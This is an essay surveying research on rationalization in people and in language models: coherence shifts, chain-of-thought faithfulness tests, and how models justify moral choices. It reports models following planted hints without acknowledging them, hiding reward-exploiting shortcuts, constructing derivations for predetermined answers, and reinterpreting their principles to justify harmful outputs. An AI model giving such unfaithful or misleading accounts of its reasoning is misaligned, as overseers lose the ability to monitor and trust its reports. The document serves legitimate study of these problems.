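In all these experiments people produce a reason or a principle to go with a verdict. Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon showed in 1999 that people also change their view of evidence they have already assessed. They first asked students to rate a series of claims in short, separate passages. One question was whether an internet message board is more like a newspaper, which is responsible for what it prints, or a telephone network, which is not. The students then read about a software company suing an investor for posting a damaging message about it on such a board. They decided who should win and rated the same claims again.

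The case was close and the students disagreed about the verdict, but most were confident in their own. Students who sided with the investor now rated nearly all the claims that helped him higher than they had before, and the others rated them lower. Each student's opinions on the different claims, which had been largely unrelated at first, now formed a coherent case for one side.

Some of these claims are unrelated to each other. For instance, whether the investor's message was true has no bearing on whether a message board resembles a newspaper. In another experiment, Holyoak and Simon described the investor favourably to some students and unfavourably to others. The description influenced the students' verdicts and also changed their views on unrelated questions such as the newspaper comparison.

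Holyoak and Simon explain these coherence shifts by modelling beliefs as a network, with positive links between beliefs that support each other and negative links between beliefs that conflict. Each belief repeatedly strengthens or weakens its neighbours until the network stabilises. If one verdict gains a slight advantage, it strengthens the claims that support it, and they strengthen the verdict in turn. A small initial advantage can therefore grow into a confident decision in which all the considerations seem to support the same verdict.

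In 2001 Simon, Holyoak and two colleagues found that the shifts begin before people commit to a verdict, so they are not just attempts to defend a decision already made. Simon and colleagues later found similar shifts when people chose between job offers, though those shifts soon faded.

In these experiments, the process of deciding produced coherence. A student who saw six separate considerations as favouring the investor could reasonably have thought his case was strong, but she saw several of them that way partly because she was already leaning towards him. She was therefore partly counting her own verdict again. In reflective equilibrium, people deliberately adjust their beliefs to fit one another. These results suggest that they also do so without noticing, so they may begin the method with judgments that already agree more than the evidence warrants.

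### In defence of after-the-fact reasons

Fiery Cushman, who helped discover the order effects on philosophers, defends rationalization in "Rationalization is rational" (2020). He agrees that people often act first and then make up the beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible, but he thinks this is useful. Instinct, habit and social norms guide much of our behaviour, and they contain information that our conscious reasoning cannot reach directly. By asking what would have justified an act, we can recover some of that information and use it elsewhere.

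Suppose a nurse always knocks before entering a patient's room because she was trained to and has never thought about it. When asked why, she says that patients need privacy. She made this reason up on the spot, and it isn't why she knocks. But it may well be why hospitals teach nurses to knock, and now that she has put it into words, she can apply it to situations her training never covered, such as discussing a patient in a lift. Cushman therefore calls rationalization a useful fiction. He sees a similar process in reflective equilibrium, when we look for principles behind verdicts we reached intuitively.

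The defence works only if whatever produced the verdict contained relevant information, as the nurse's habit did. A strip of glue on a clipboard and the order of two trolley cases contain none. An instinct or custom may also contain information about the wrong thing. The custom that husbands should rule their wives survived partly because it suited husbands, so a reason recovered from it might explain why men kept the custom but not justify it. An ill-grounded explanation of a moral judgment can also lead people to adopt other ill-grounded beliefs, as *Stranger than Fiction* describes.

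Some reasons that seem to come after the verdict may have come long before it. Fine's *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?* argues that automatic judgments can result from earlier reasoning that has become a habit. Someone who worked out years ago why eating meat is wrong may now feel immediate disapproval when she sees a steak. If she then gives her old argument, she is remembering it rather than inventing it. Researchers who record only what people say in a single session would have trouble telling the difference.

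Another defence is that people reason badly alone but well with others. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in 2011 that people evolved to reason so they could persuade others and assess what others tell them. If so, people should be lazy and one-sided about their own arguments but more careful with other people's. In 2016 Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier, Johansson and Hall tested this with a version of the choice blindness trick. Participants solved logic problems and explained their answers. Later they evaluated explanations presented as other people's, one of which was their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected their own argument, and they did so more often when their answer had been wrong.

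Logic problems have answers that everyone can eventually accept, which may not be true of moral questions. Criticism also helps most when the critics don't share the bias. Kant could have discussed marriage with his neighbours for years without hearing a serious objection to the husband's authority. And people sometimes give in to a challenge when they shouldn't. In the interviews by Royzman and colleagues, 17 students objected to what Julie and Mark did because it broke a moral rule or because it could have caused harm. The interviewer assured them that no harm had occurred, which answered neither objection, but 15 of the 17 still withdrew at least one reason.

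## Whether a language model's stated reasons produced its answer

Psychologists can rarely check whether the reason a person gives helped produce their verdict, but language models are easier to test. Researchers can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, change one detail of the question, rewrite the model's reasoning halfway through, and record the network's internal activity. Most of these tests use questions of fact, logic or arithmetic instead of moral dilemmas, because a known right answer makes it easier to see when something has interfered with the answer the model gives.

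An explanation is faithful if it reports the factors that actually produced the answer. Many models write a chain of thought before answering, but the answer may not depend on it. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using the question and everything it has written so far as input. The reasoning can therefore influence the answer, but if the model can work out the answer from the question alone, the reasoning may have no effect.

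### Planting a cue

The most common test plants a cue that points to one answer and compares the model's answers with and without it. If the cue changes the answer but the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation has left out a cause of the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues used this test in 2023. According to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*, they arranged the answers to worked examples in a pattern, or attributed a suggested answer to an authority, and models followed these cues without mentioning them. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, accepts that these results refute the simple view that the question determines the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer.

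In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues gave six kinds of hint to reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that didn't mention the hint tended to be longer than those that did. When models learned in training to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

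Young then gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 models that anyone can download. When a hint drove a model's answer, the chain of thought mentioned the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Models mentioned hints least often (35.5% of the time) when the hint presented an answer as one they had already given, which recalls the people who defended survey answers that researchers had secretly reversed.

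Some of the newest measurements, from October 2026, appear in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026). Dhoot and colleagues tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on difficult science questions that each model could usually answer correctly. They planted a wrong answer as a hint in a tag next to the question, and all eleven models gave that answer more often than without the hint. They measured unacknowledged use of the hint as the share of questions on which a model followed it without saying so, minus the share on which the model chose the same wrong answer with no hint. The result ranged from 3 percentage points for two of the models to 38 for GPT-5.5.

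They also traced how the habit develops in OLMo 3, whose developers publish its intermediate versions. After learning to imitate written examples, the model often derived the correct answer, noted that the planted answer was different, and wrote that it would give the planted answer anyway. After the next stage, in which it learned from comparisons between better and worse responses, it followed hints less often. When it did follow one, it tended to find a derivation that ended at the planted answer and present this as its own reasoning. In this family of models, training clearly replaced open deference to the hint with rationalization, but the pattern may not be general.

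Cue tests show that a hint influenced the answer, which is hard to show with people. They are weaker evidence that the stated reasons had no influence. A hint may decide between two answers that the model also had reasons for, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a critique from 2025, objects that researchers wrongly equate omitting a hint with being unfaithful. The objection has some merit, since no explanation mentions every cause, but the factor that changed the answer is the one a reader most needs to know.

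The percentages also depend on the counting method. Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 answers and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between 39.7% and 89.9% is too large to be explained by the choice of method.

### Cutting and editing the reasoning

Another test is to interfere with the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's chain of thought short after each sentence and asked for an answer at once. If the model gives the same answer with half the reasoning, or none, the part removed was probably unnecessary. The chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

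Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. They changed the 24% to 20%, and the model continued from there and arrived at 6%. That was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67%. The written steps clearly affected the answer in this case.

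Larger models relied on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. The same happened with addition, where models also relied less on their reasoning when the sums were easier. This is probably because a more capable model can answer more questions without writing anything down. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) made a model rely more on its reasoning by having it split a question into smaller ones and answer those separately.

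Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a larger version of the test on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. They took questions it had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue. The corrupted step led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school mathematics, 22.3% on exam questions from many subjects, and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning problems. The kind of error differed between these sets, so they also compared errors of the same kind. Changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time on hard multistep arithmetic, about 16 times as often as on school mathematics.

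A model that ignores a mistake planted in its written reasoning may be doing the right thing. If it already has the correct answer, it can either keep that answer, which then no longer follows from the reasoning, or follow the mistake and answer incorrectly. We would usually want it to keep the correct answer, ideally after pointing out the mistake.

These tests show whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, but reasoning can pass them without being faithful. Suppose a hint leads a model to choose favourable facts, and those facts then lead it to the hinted answer. Deleting the facts changes the answer, so the reasoning passes the test even though it omits the hint that determined which facts the model chose.

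### Asking the question both ways round

Both kinds of test are artificial because researchers either plant a cue or tamper with the reasoning. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) did neither in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked 15 models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", which must have opposite answers.

For example, the Ajay River is in India and the Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the river was south of the salt flat, it correctly answered no 198 times out of 200. In the response they print, it compared the hemispheres of the two places. When they asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered no 126 times out of 200. In one of those responses, it argued that places on different continents are not south of each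 other in any meaningful sense. Someone who saw only one of the questions might find either argument persuasive.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model did far worse on one question than on the other and the errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. Of 4,834 pairs, GPT-4o-mini answered 13.49% unfaithfully, DeepSeek-R1 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning 0.04% (two pairs). Reasoning models mostly did better, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unfaithful on slightly more pairs when it could reason for longer. With a short limit, it often declined to answer for lack of information, whereas with a long one it sometimes invented grounds for a yes or a no.

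Some of these failures may occur because rewording a question changes which facts a model retrieves. If so, the model's stated reasons may still have produced its answer each time. In about half of a typical model's unfaithful pairs, only the facts changed. But in another 18%, the model used the same facts both times and switched to a different argument, which a difference in recall can't explain.

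The low rates for the best models are encouraging, but the test detects only influences that produce contradictions. A model that always picked the more famous of two films as the longer one would answer both questions consistently and pass, even if its stated reasoning never mentioned fame. Arcuschin and colleagues also note that unfaithfulness is harder to detect where several answers are defensible, as they often are in ethics.

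### Reading the answer before the reasoning begins

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, also looked inside the network, trying to read a model's answer from its internal activity just before it wrote its first word of reasoning. They tested five fairly small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question, one of which asked whether a behaviour was socially acceptable.

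A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers. Cox and colleagues averaged these lists over 500 training questions, separately for those the model went on to answer yes and those it went on to answer no. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and they scored each new question by how closely its activity pointed that way. They calculated how often a question the model would answer yes scored higher than one it would answer no. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The results were above 0.99 for every model on social behaviour but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic puzzles, probably because the models worked out more of those answers as they wrote.

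Being able to predict an answer doesn't show that it was already settled, because a good hunch can also predict the outcome of an honest investigation. But when Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning about social behaviour with an ellipsis, the models changed at most 2% of their answers, so the reasoning seems to have contributed little. When they substituted reasoning that pointed to the opposite conclusion, the models changed between 10% and 38% of those answers, so the early answers could still change.

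Cox and colleagues then pushed the internal activity along the same direction while the model wrote. This often reversed the answer, more often than equally large pushes in random directions did. Sometimes the model invented a premise to support the new answer. One model had judged that telling on people is inappropriate, but after the push it wrote that telling on people is also known as whistleblowing and is generally seen as commendable. Many readers would accept that justification, even though the experimenters had chosen the verdict.

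Most of the reversed answers came with worse arguments than that. When Cox and colleagues had another model classify the arguments for 200 of them, 47 had a false premise that supported the conclusion, 40 had true premises that did not support it, and 108 had both faults. Because the push continued until the model gave its answer, it may have acted partly on the answer itself. In the one reasoning model they tried, they predicted answers less accurately on most tasks, and the push had almost no more effect than a random one. The results are strong evidence about small models giving quick verdicts, but much weaker evidence about the reasoning models many people now use.

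Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, combined this approach with planted hints. They used a model's internal activity before it began reasoning to predict whether it would switch to the hinted answer. These predictions were about as accurate as GPT-5 nano's judgments after reading the whole chain of thought. Mirtaheri and Belkin left out cases where the chain of thought mentioned the hint. GPT-5 nano is a small model, and a more capable one might have noticed more.

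### Answers fixed in advance and unfaithful accounts

An answer fixed in advance can still have a faithful explanation. A doctor may recognise chickenpox at a glance from the blisters and only afterwards give them as her reason. Lanham and colleagues make the same point about models, but add that reasoning with no effect on the answer has more ways to be unfaithful.

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that a model's stated reasons can differ from what produced its answer. They measured how strongly three small models favoured one answer before any reasoning. When the preference was strong, the model usually kept its answer after reasoning, even if it was wrong, and its reasoning was shorter and gave fewer grounds for rejecting the alternatives. This resembles confirmation bias in people, who tend to look for evidence that supports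 what they already think.

Wan and colleagues use "unfaithfulness" more narrowly, for a final answer that doesn't match the one the written reasoning supports. It followed a different pattern, occurring more often when the initial preference was weak. So a model may keep its first answer and still give reasoning that matches it, or change its answer without following its written reasoning. Their measure would miss a chain of thought that supports the answer but leaves out what produced it.

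Readers can't reliably spot reasoning that a model wrote to reach a known answer. Developers sometimes give a model a question together with its answer and have it write the steps in between, to use as training material. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end. The reasoning then shared fewer words with the answer, which made it look more like a genuine derivation, but it depended on the answer more. The paper measured this dependence by how much seeing the answer helped a model predict each next word of the reasoning.

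### When the task needs the reasoning

Defenders of chain of thought reply that most of these tests use questions a model can answer without it. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests asking whether the text contains enough information to monitor a model in practice. It recommends treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps with long or complicated tasks, rather than as an account of how the model thinks. A model has to write down any calculation it can't do internally.

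In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues tested this on Gemini models with hints that took some work to decode, and Dhoot and colleagues repeated the test on their eleven models. The simple hint gave the wrong answer directly, while the complex one gave a sum whose result pointed to it. For most models, the rate of following a complex hint without mentioning it was barely above chance. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the complex hints, but it nearly always wrote that it was doing so. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found a similar contrast in mathematics, where models mentioned correct hints over 80% of the time when the hints were equations, but often less than 10% of the time when they were bare answers.

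This is the best reason to take written reasoning seriously, and it agrees with the finding that planted mistakes do more damage on harder tasks. Dhoot and colleagues can't tell whether models failed to decode the complex hints or were less inclined to use them once they had to reason openly. They also found that models often wrote out the decoding when they could have done it silently. This is good news for now, but further training could remove the habit because models don't need it.

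The reply is less reassuring about moral verdicts. On the questions about social behaviour, writing out the reasoning raised or lowered the accuracy of Cox's five models by less than three percentage points. The models didn't need written reasoning to answer, so their real grounds need not have appeared in the text. A harder case, such as how to divide an estate among six relatives with conflicting claims, might well need it. But Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on written reasoning, so fewer tasks will probably need it as models become more capable.

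### Judging the argument and predicting the model

Suppose a user asks a model whether to break a promise to a friend and mentions that he would rather keep it. The model tells him to keep it because his friend has made plans that depend on him, but his stated preference is what determined the answer. The model's argument may still be good. The user can check that his friend has made these plans, and they are a reason to keep the promise however the model reached its answer.

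But the explanation doesn't show him how the model reached its verdict, and it would mislead him about the advice other users would get. Some researchers measure faithfulness by whether an explanation helps people predict the model's answers to related questions. This explanation would fail that test. It would lead him to expect the same advice for anyone whose friend had made plans, but a user who mentioned wanting to break his promise might well get the answer that friends should be flexible.

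## How language models justify moral choices

Moral dilemmas seldom have a known right answer, so researchers who give them to language models have tended to classify the reasons the models write and compare them with the models' choices or with the reasons people give. This method can show which kinds of argument models tend to use, but it is less good at showing whether an argument influenced the choice.

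### High-minded reasons

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg asked people whether Heinz, a man who can't afford the drug that would save his dying wife, should steal it. Kohlberg cared less about their verdicts than about their reasons, which he sorted into six stages of moral development. At the first two stages, people appeal to punishment or self-interest; at the next two, to other people's expectations or law and order; and at the last two, to rights, social contracts or universal principles.

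In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) applied these stages to more than 600 responses from 13 models. The models answered six well-known dilemmas, including Heinz, a trolley case and a broken promise. The prompts asked a plain question, told the model to think step by step, or told it to answer as a moral philosopher. Another language model assigned each response to a stage, and placed 86% at Stages 5 and 6, compared with about 20% in the human reference figures, where Stage 4 is the most common. The wording of the instructions made no significant difference, and even the smallest model averaged Stage 5.17.

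Kasat and colleagues also found that some models gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices more typical of Stage 3 or 4, a mismatch they call moral decoupling. They suggest that models engage in "moral ventriloquism", meaning that alignment training has taught the models how mature moral reasoning sounds without teaching them to reason that way. They accept that they can't prove this from the models' responses alone.

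High scores on tests of moral reasoning are weak evidence that language models rationalize their moral choices. Models learn from a great deal of philosophy and law, and developers then reward them for answers that show concern for rights and harm. We would expect such a model to write in the language of Kohlberg's Stage 5 whether or not its reasons produced its choices. A panel of constitutional judges would probably score well above average too, and we wouldn't conclude from this that they were rationalizing. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025) points out that models have no childhood, so a high stage may show only fluency in the language of principles.

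Kasat and colleagues recognise that Kohlberg's top stages resemble what developers train models for. Their partial control is a model tuned for programming, which they say had less moral training and scored lower. But in their table it averages 5.33, higher than GPT-4o and five other models not tuned for programming.

The comparison with people has problems as well. Kasat and colleagues take their human baseline partly from the Moral Machine, an online experiment. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* says the experiment was designed to gauge public opinion on what self-driving cars should do in an emergency. It recorded which lives people would save, so it can't be used to estimate how many people reason at each of Kohlberg's stages. The figures for the models are also inconsistent. One chart shows Stage 4 responses from only two of the 13 models, at about 11% of each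 model's responses, and almost no responses at lower stages. That would put roughly 98% of all responses in the top two stages instead of 86%.

Three models gave similar scores as judges, but their training was similar, so they may all score elevated language too highly. Kasat and colleagues did not check the scores against human ones. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) calls this a bootstrapping problem, because we would have to know that the judge was morally competent before relying on it to assess other models.

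Decoupling, a mismatch between a model's reasons and its choice, may not be better evidence, because finding one requires assigning choices to stages, and Kohlberg's theory doesn't do that. People at any stage can argue that Heinz should steal the drug or that he shouldn't. Kasat and colleagues treat breaking the rule as the principled choice in one of their charts. A model that tells a patient the truth because she has a right to know might then count as decoupled, even though its reason supports its choice.

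Kasat and colleagues measured the association between models' reasons and their choices using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). They got 0.61, which they describe as strong, and conclude that most models' reasons broadly match their choices. This is evidence against a general failure to connect the two, but not against rationalization, since a model that made a choice and then wrote whatever reason suited it would also show a close match.

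*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Simmons that models adjust their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. It also cites evidence that moral concepts in models are more than surface vocabulary. Karami and colleagues could tell from a model's internal activity which kind of moral concern a text involved. But a model can represent a concept without using it to decide, so neither finding establishes what produces models' moral choices.

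### Reasons given before and after a choice

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) wrote 640 short dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes fail, so that it can save only one of two groups. The groups contained one to five people and differed in age, gender, fitness or social status. In one condition the models reasoned step by step before deciding, and in the other they decided first and explained afterwards.

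A judge model labelled the reasons using a list of 16 types. Eight types were consequentialist, meaning they concern outcomes, such as saving the most lives or saving whoever will contribute most to society. The other eight were deontological, meaning they concern duties, rights or fairness, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. In a sample the researchers labelled by hand, about 85% of the judge's labels were correct.

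| Average across models | Reasons first | Choice first |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist share of reasons minus deontological share | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Preference for saving the larger group (0 = never, 1 = always) | 0.79 | 0.64 |

About 53% of the reasons models gave before choosing were consequentialist, compared with about 62% of those they gave afterwards. Samway and colleagues describe the earlier reasoning as mainly deontological, but their own average shows slightly more consequentialist reasons than deontological ones.

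Models that chose before giving their reasons cited outcomes more often, yet saved fewer people. Samway and colleagues suspect that a model that must answer immediately relies on associations with different kinds of people and then constructs a justification. For example, it might save one doctor instead of five criminals, then cite all the patients the doctor will treat.

This may well be rationalization, but the numbers could have other explanations. Since the order also changed the choices, the two sets of reasons partly defend different decisions. A model that saves the doctor may have done so because doctors are useful, in which case its explanation is faithful even if we dislike it. People mention considerations on both sides while they deliberate, but when they explain a decision they usually give only the ones that decided it. If models do the same, a model might consider equality,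 decide by counting lives, and later mention only the count. The share of consequentialist reasons would then rise even though the model's grounds for choosing had not changed.

The labels are debatable too, as Samway and colleagues acknowledge. They class treating everyone equally as a deontological reason, but it can also support saving the larger group, since five lives count for more than one if each counts equally. Models that gave this reason more often also tended to save the larger group.

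Reasons that models gave before choosing were more closely correlated with how often they saved the larger group than reasons they gave afterward. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that the earlier reasoning is more faithful, though they note that a correlation can't establish what caused the choices. An explanation written after a choice may still describe the model's real grounds, but it cannot have influenced the choice. The rise from 0.64 to 0.79 suggests that reasoning written beforehand did.

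*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tested whether moral reflection affects a model's choices more than other writing does. It used two models, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3, that sometimes acted against their own moral judgments. Before acting, each model either thought about what was at stake or restated the situation in detail without evaluating it, under the same length limit. Llama 3.1 favoured the action it judged wrong only about 30% as much after thinking about the stakes as after restating the situation. For OLMo 3, the figure was about 72%. Moral reflection therefore had an effect beyond that of extra writing, although simply naming the relevant norm accounted for about a third of that effect in OLMo 3.

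Samway and colleagues also found that models gave more deontological reasons when the groups were the same size and more consequentialist ones when the sizes differed. This contrast was greater in more capable models. One simple principle covers both situations: save more lives if you can, and otherwise treat people as equals. "Save the most people" gives no guidance when the groups are equal, so a model can change its type of reason without picking whichever theory is convenient. Such a change is suspicious only if nothing relevant in the case has changed.

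### Keeping a principle and changing what it covers

A model can also keep the wording of a principle but reinterpret it. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught a small model a set of principles, then gave it further training that rewarded breaking one of them. Afterward, 92% of the model's harmful answers included an argument that its principles did not apply. The figure was 34% for a version without the initial teaching, which often gave no justification.

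In these cases, the model's conduct still fits its principle, but only because the model has narrowed the principle. Anyone who accepts a rule against serious harm can narrow it by deciding that the harm in question isn't serious. The arguments also seem to have had little effect on the models' behavior. By the end of the further training, both versions gave harmful answers about equally often. The principles may have slowed the change at first, but eventually the model mainly explained them away.

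Explaining what the principles are for might help, since Väyrynen's principles are harder to bend once someone has named their basis. Li and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Model Spec Midtraining*, comparing bare rules with the same rules plus an explanation of the values behind them. Khursheed and colleagues report that the explanations made models less likely to reinterpret their rules to justify breaking them.

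Khursheed and colleagues did not find this benefit in their experiment. They taught one group of models the principles without reasons, told a second group to follow the principles because they were the models' own, and, for a third group, derived the rest of the principles from a single value. After the further training, all three groups argued about equally often that the principle against harm did not apply.

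The two results are compatible. Li and colleagues did not test whether the benefit survives training that rewards the opposite behaviour, and such training may overcome an explanation that discourages reinterpretation. The value Khursheed and colleagues chose was also only indirectly connected to harm to victims, so it may have been a poor guide to which exceptions were legitimate. They trained one small model once with each set of principles, which is too little to show that explanations never help.

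### Telling moral reasoning from its imitation

In *Nature*, Haas and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance, giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, giving them because of morally relevant considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the main difficulty they raise, the facsimile problem. A good answer may come from reasoning about the case or from reproducing patterns in the training data, and one can't tell which from the answer alone.

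Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, explained the paper's proposals to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service. Models have been trained on the classic dilemmas and decades of commentary on them, so researchers need new ones. One example in the paper involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. A model that only matches patterns might condemn this as incest, even if nobody involved has had sex with a relative.

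Researchers should then change one detail at a time. Some details should affect the answer. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if you are planning a surprise party. Other details, such as the day of the week, should have no effect. Haas and colleagues also recommend varying the wording and format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

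Like the tests with planted cues, this approach shows which details affect an answer without relying on the model's own explanation. A model that merely imitates moral reasoning could pass on familiar cases, but it should fail more often as the cases become less familiar.

The method's main weakness is that the researcher has to know which details matter. The day of the week clearly doesn't, but it is much harder to say whether it matters that a diverted trolley would have looped back, and Kamm and her critics would score a model's answers differently. Haas and colleagues also point out that moral norms vary between cultures, and suggest that we may need separate tests for different cultures. The method is therefore most useful where nearly everyone agrees about which details are relevant.

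In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a clearly irrelevant factor, the order in which two options appear, affects models' moral choices. They asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, for example a betrayal of one's group or an act of unfairness, covering all 21 pairs of seven kinds of wrong. If a model weighs the values at stake, its choices should form a ranking, without cycles in which A is worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A.

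The models' more likely choices formed a consistent ranking of seven items in 36 of 60 sets, whereas coin tosses would do so only about 0.24% of the time (7!/2^21). But when Wasson and colleagues swapped the order of the two options in every pair, the ranking or the pattern of inconsistencies changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one comparison, physical harm went from the worst wrong to the second least bad in Grok's ranking. A ranking that depends on the order of the options is at most a weak moral commitment, though people show order effects too, including the philosophers whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested.

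When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all the sets and both orders, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. But for three of those models, the average ranking didn't match the ranking in any single set. Wasson and colleagues call the averaged coherence illusory, which goes a little too far, because pure noise would be unlikely to give four models nearly the same ranking, especially one that agrees with most people about the worst and least bad wrongs. The averages probably reflect a real tendency, but a user can't rely on them to predict how a model will weigh the values in the next case. The models also had to choose without reasoning first, so they might do better if allowed to reason.

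Zhu and Lazar (2026) think the pessimism about models' moral reasoning has gone too far. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, they re-examined MoReBench, a collection of dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. Models' free-form answers covered about 70% of these points at best. Zhu and Lazar argue that this comparison was unfair because nobody puts every consideration into one answer. When they asked three leading models to write lists as the philosophers had, the models' lists included 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. In a larger comparison, the number of distinct points that only the models listed was more than twice the number that only the philosophers listed.

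This is good evidence that models can recognise what matters in a dilemma, which is part of moral competence, but it doesn't show that those considerations decide their answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, captured 86% of the points humans made when it wrote a list but only 54% in its free-form answers. Zhu and Lazar treat organising considerations into a sound judgment as a separate, harder skill. A long list of relevant considerations also gives a model more to choose from when defending a verdict it has already reached.

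## Arguing well for opposite moral conclusions

A model that can list most of the considerations in a dilemma can also pick out the ones that favour either answer. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested ChatGPT for *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* in December 2022, two weeks after its release. They asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then showed people one of these answers before asking about a trolley case. In the footbridge case, 63% of those who read an argument for the sacrifice thought it right to push a man off the bridge, compared with 25% of those who read an argument against. Across the experiment, 80% of people said they would have reached the same judgment without the advice.

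ChatGPT's arguments may have had little effect on people's judgments. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) repeated the footbridge experiment with 1,269 people, but removed the argument from some of the answers, leaving only the recommendation. With the argument, 70% approved of pushing after advice to push and 27% after advice not to. Without it, 77% and 23% approved. People who followed the advice found it more plausible on average when it came with an argument, so the argument seems to have made the advice look better without making it more influential. Krügel and his co-authors suggest that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a dilemma and rationalize their judgment afterwards.

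### Twenty dilemmas with a one-sided model

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) let people argue with an LLM, whereas the earlier participants only read a transcript. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o, a 2024 model much weaker than today's, to reason from duties and another to reason from consequences.

They measured the effect with a method called process dissociation. If someone refuses to push the man off the footbridge, we can't tell whether she feels strongly about killing or just cares little about the five. The method therefore uses two kinds of dilemma. In ten of them, harming someone produces the better outcome, so duty and consequences conflict. In the other ten, a similar harm achieves too little to be worth it, so both count against it. The method assumes that a person follows consequences with probability *U* and,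 when she doesn't, follows duty with probability *D*. This gives

*U* = share of harms rejected when both count against them − share rejected when they conflict

*D* = share rejected when they conflict ÷ (1 − *U*)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten pointless harms and four of the ten beneficial ones has a *U* of 0.5 and a *D* of 0.8. *D* is undefined when *U* is 1, and Lyu and colleagues excluded the few people with that score.

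In the first study, 124 people judged all 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each one with one of the two models and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again. Those who talked to the duty model scored higher on duty than before, while their consequence scores barely changed. The consequence model had the reverse effect. Just after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on duty and 0.98 on consequences. Two weeks later they still differed by 0.53 and 0.73.

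Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the models' principles. That is possible, but people discussed the same 20 dilemmas that the researchers used to score them, so some may have just remembered what they had decided. A final test with new dilemmas would have shown whether they had learned a principle or only remembered their answers. Lyu and colleagues also suggest that the shift towards consequences lasts longer than the shift towards duty, because only the duty scores fell significantly in the last two weeks. But the averages fell by similar amounts (0.23 and 0.16), so this is weak evidence of a difference.

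The second study added a control group that talked to no model. After the dilemmas, 274 Americans rated 11 proposed policies that the models had not discussed, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions, the death penalty and the torture of terrorists. People who had talked to the duty model scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on duty than the control group. Lyu and colleagues estimate that this increase lowered agreement with ten of the policies, and willingness to vote for all eleven, by roughly 0.2 to 0.5 points on seven-point scales. The consequence model raised consequence scores by 0.67 standard deviations, but the researchers found no such effect on policy views.

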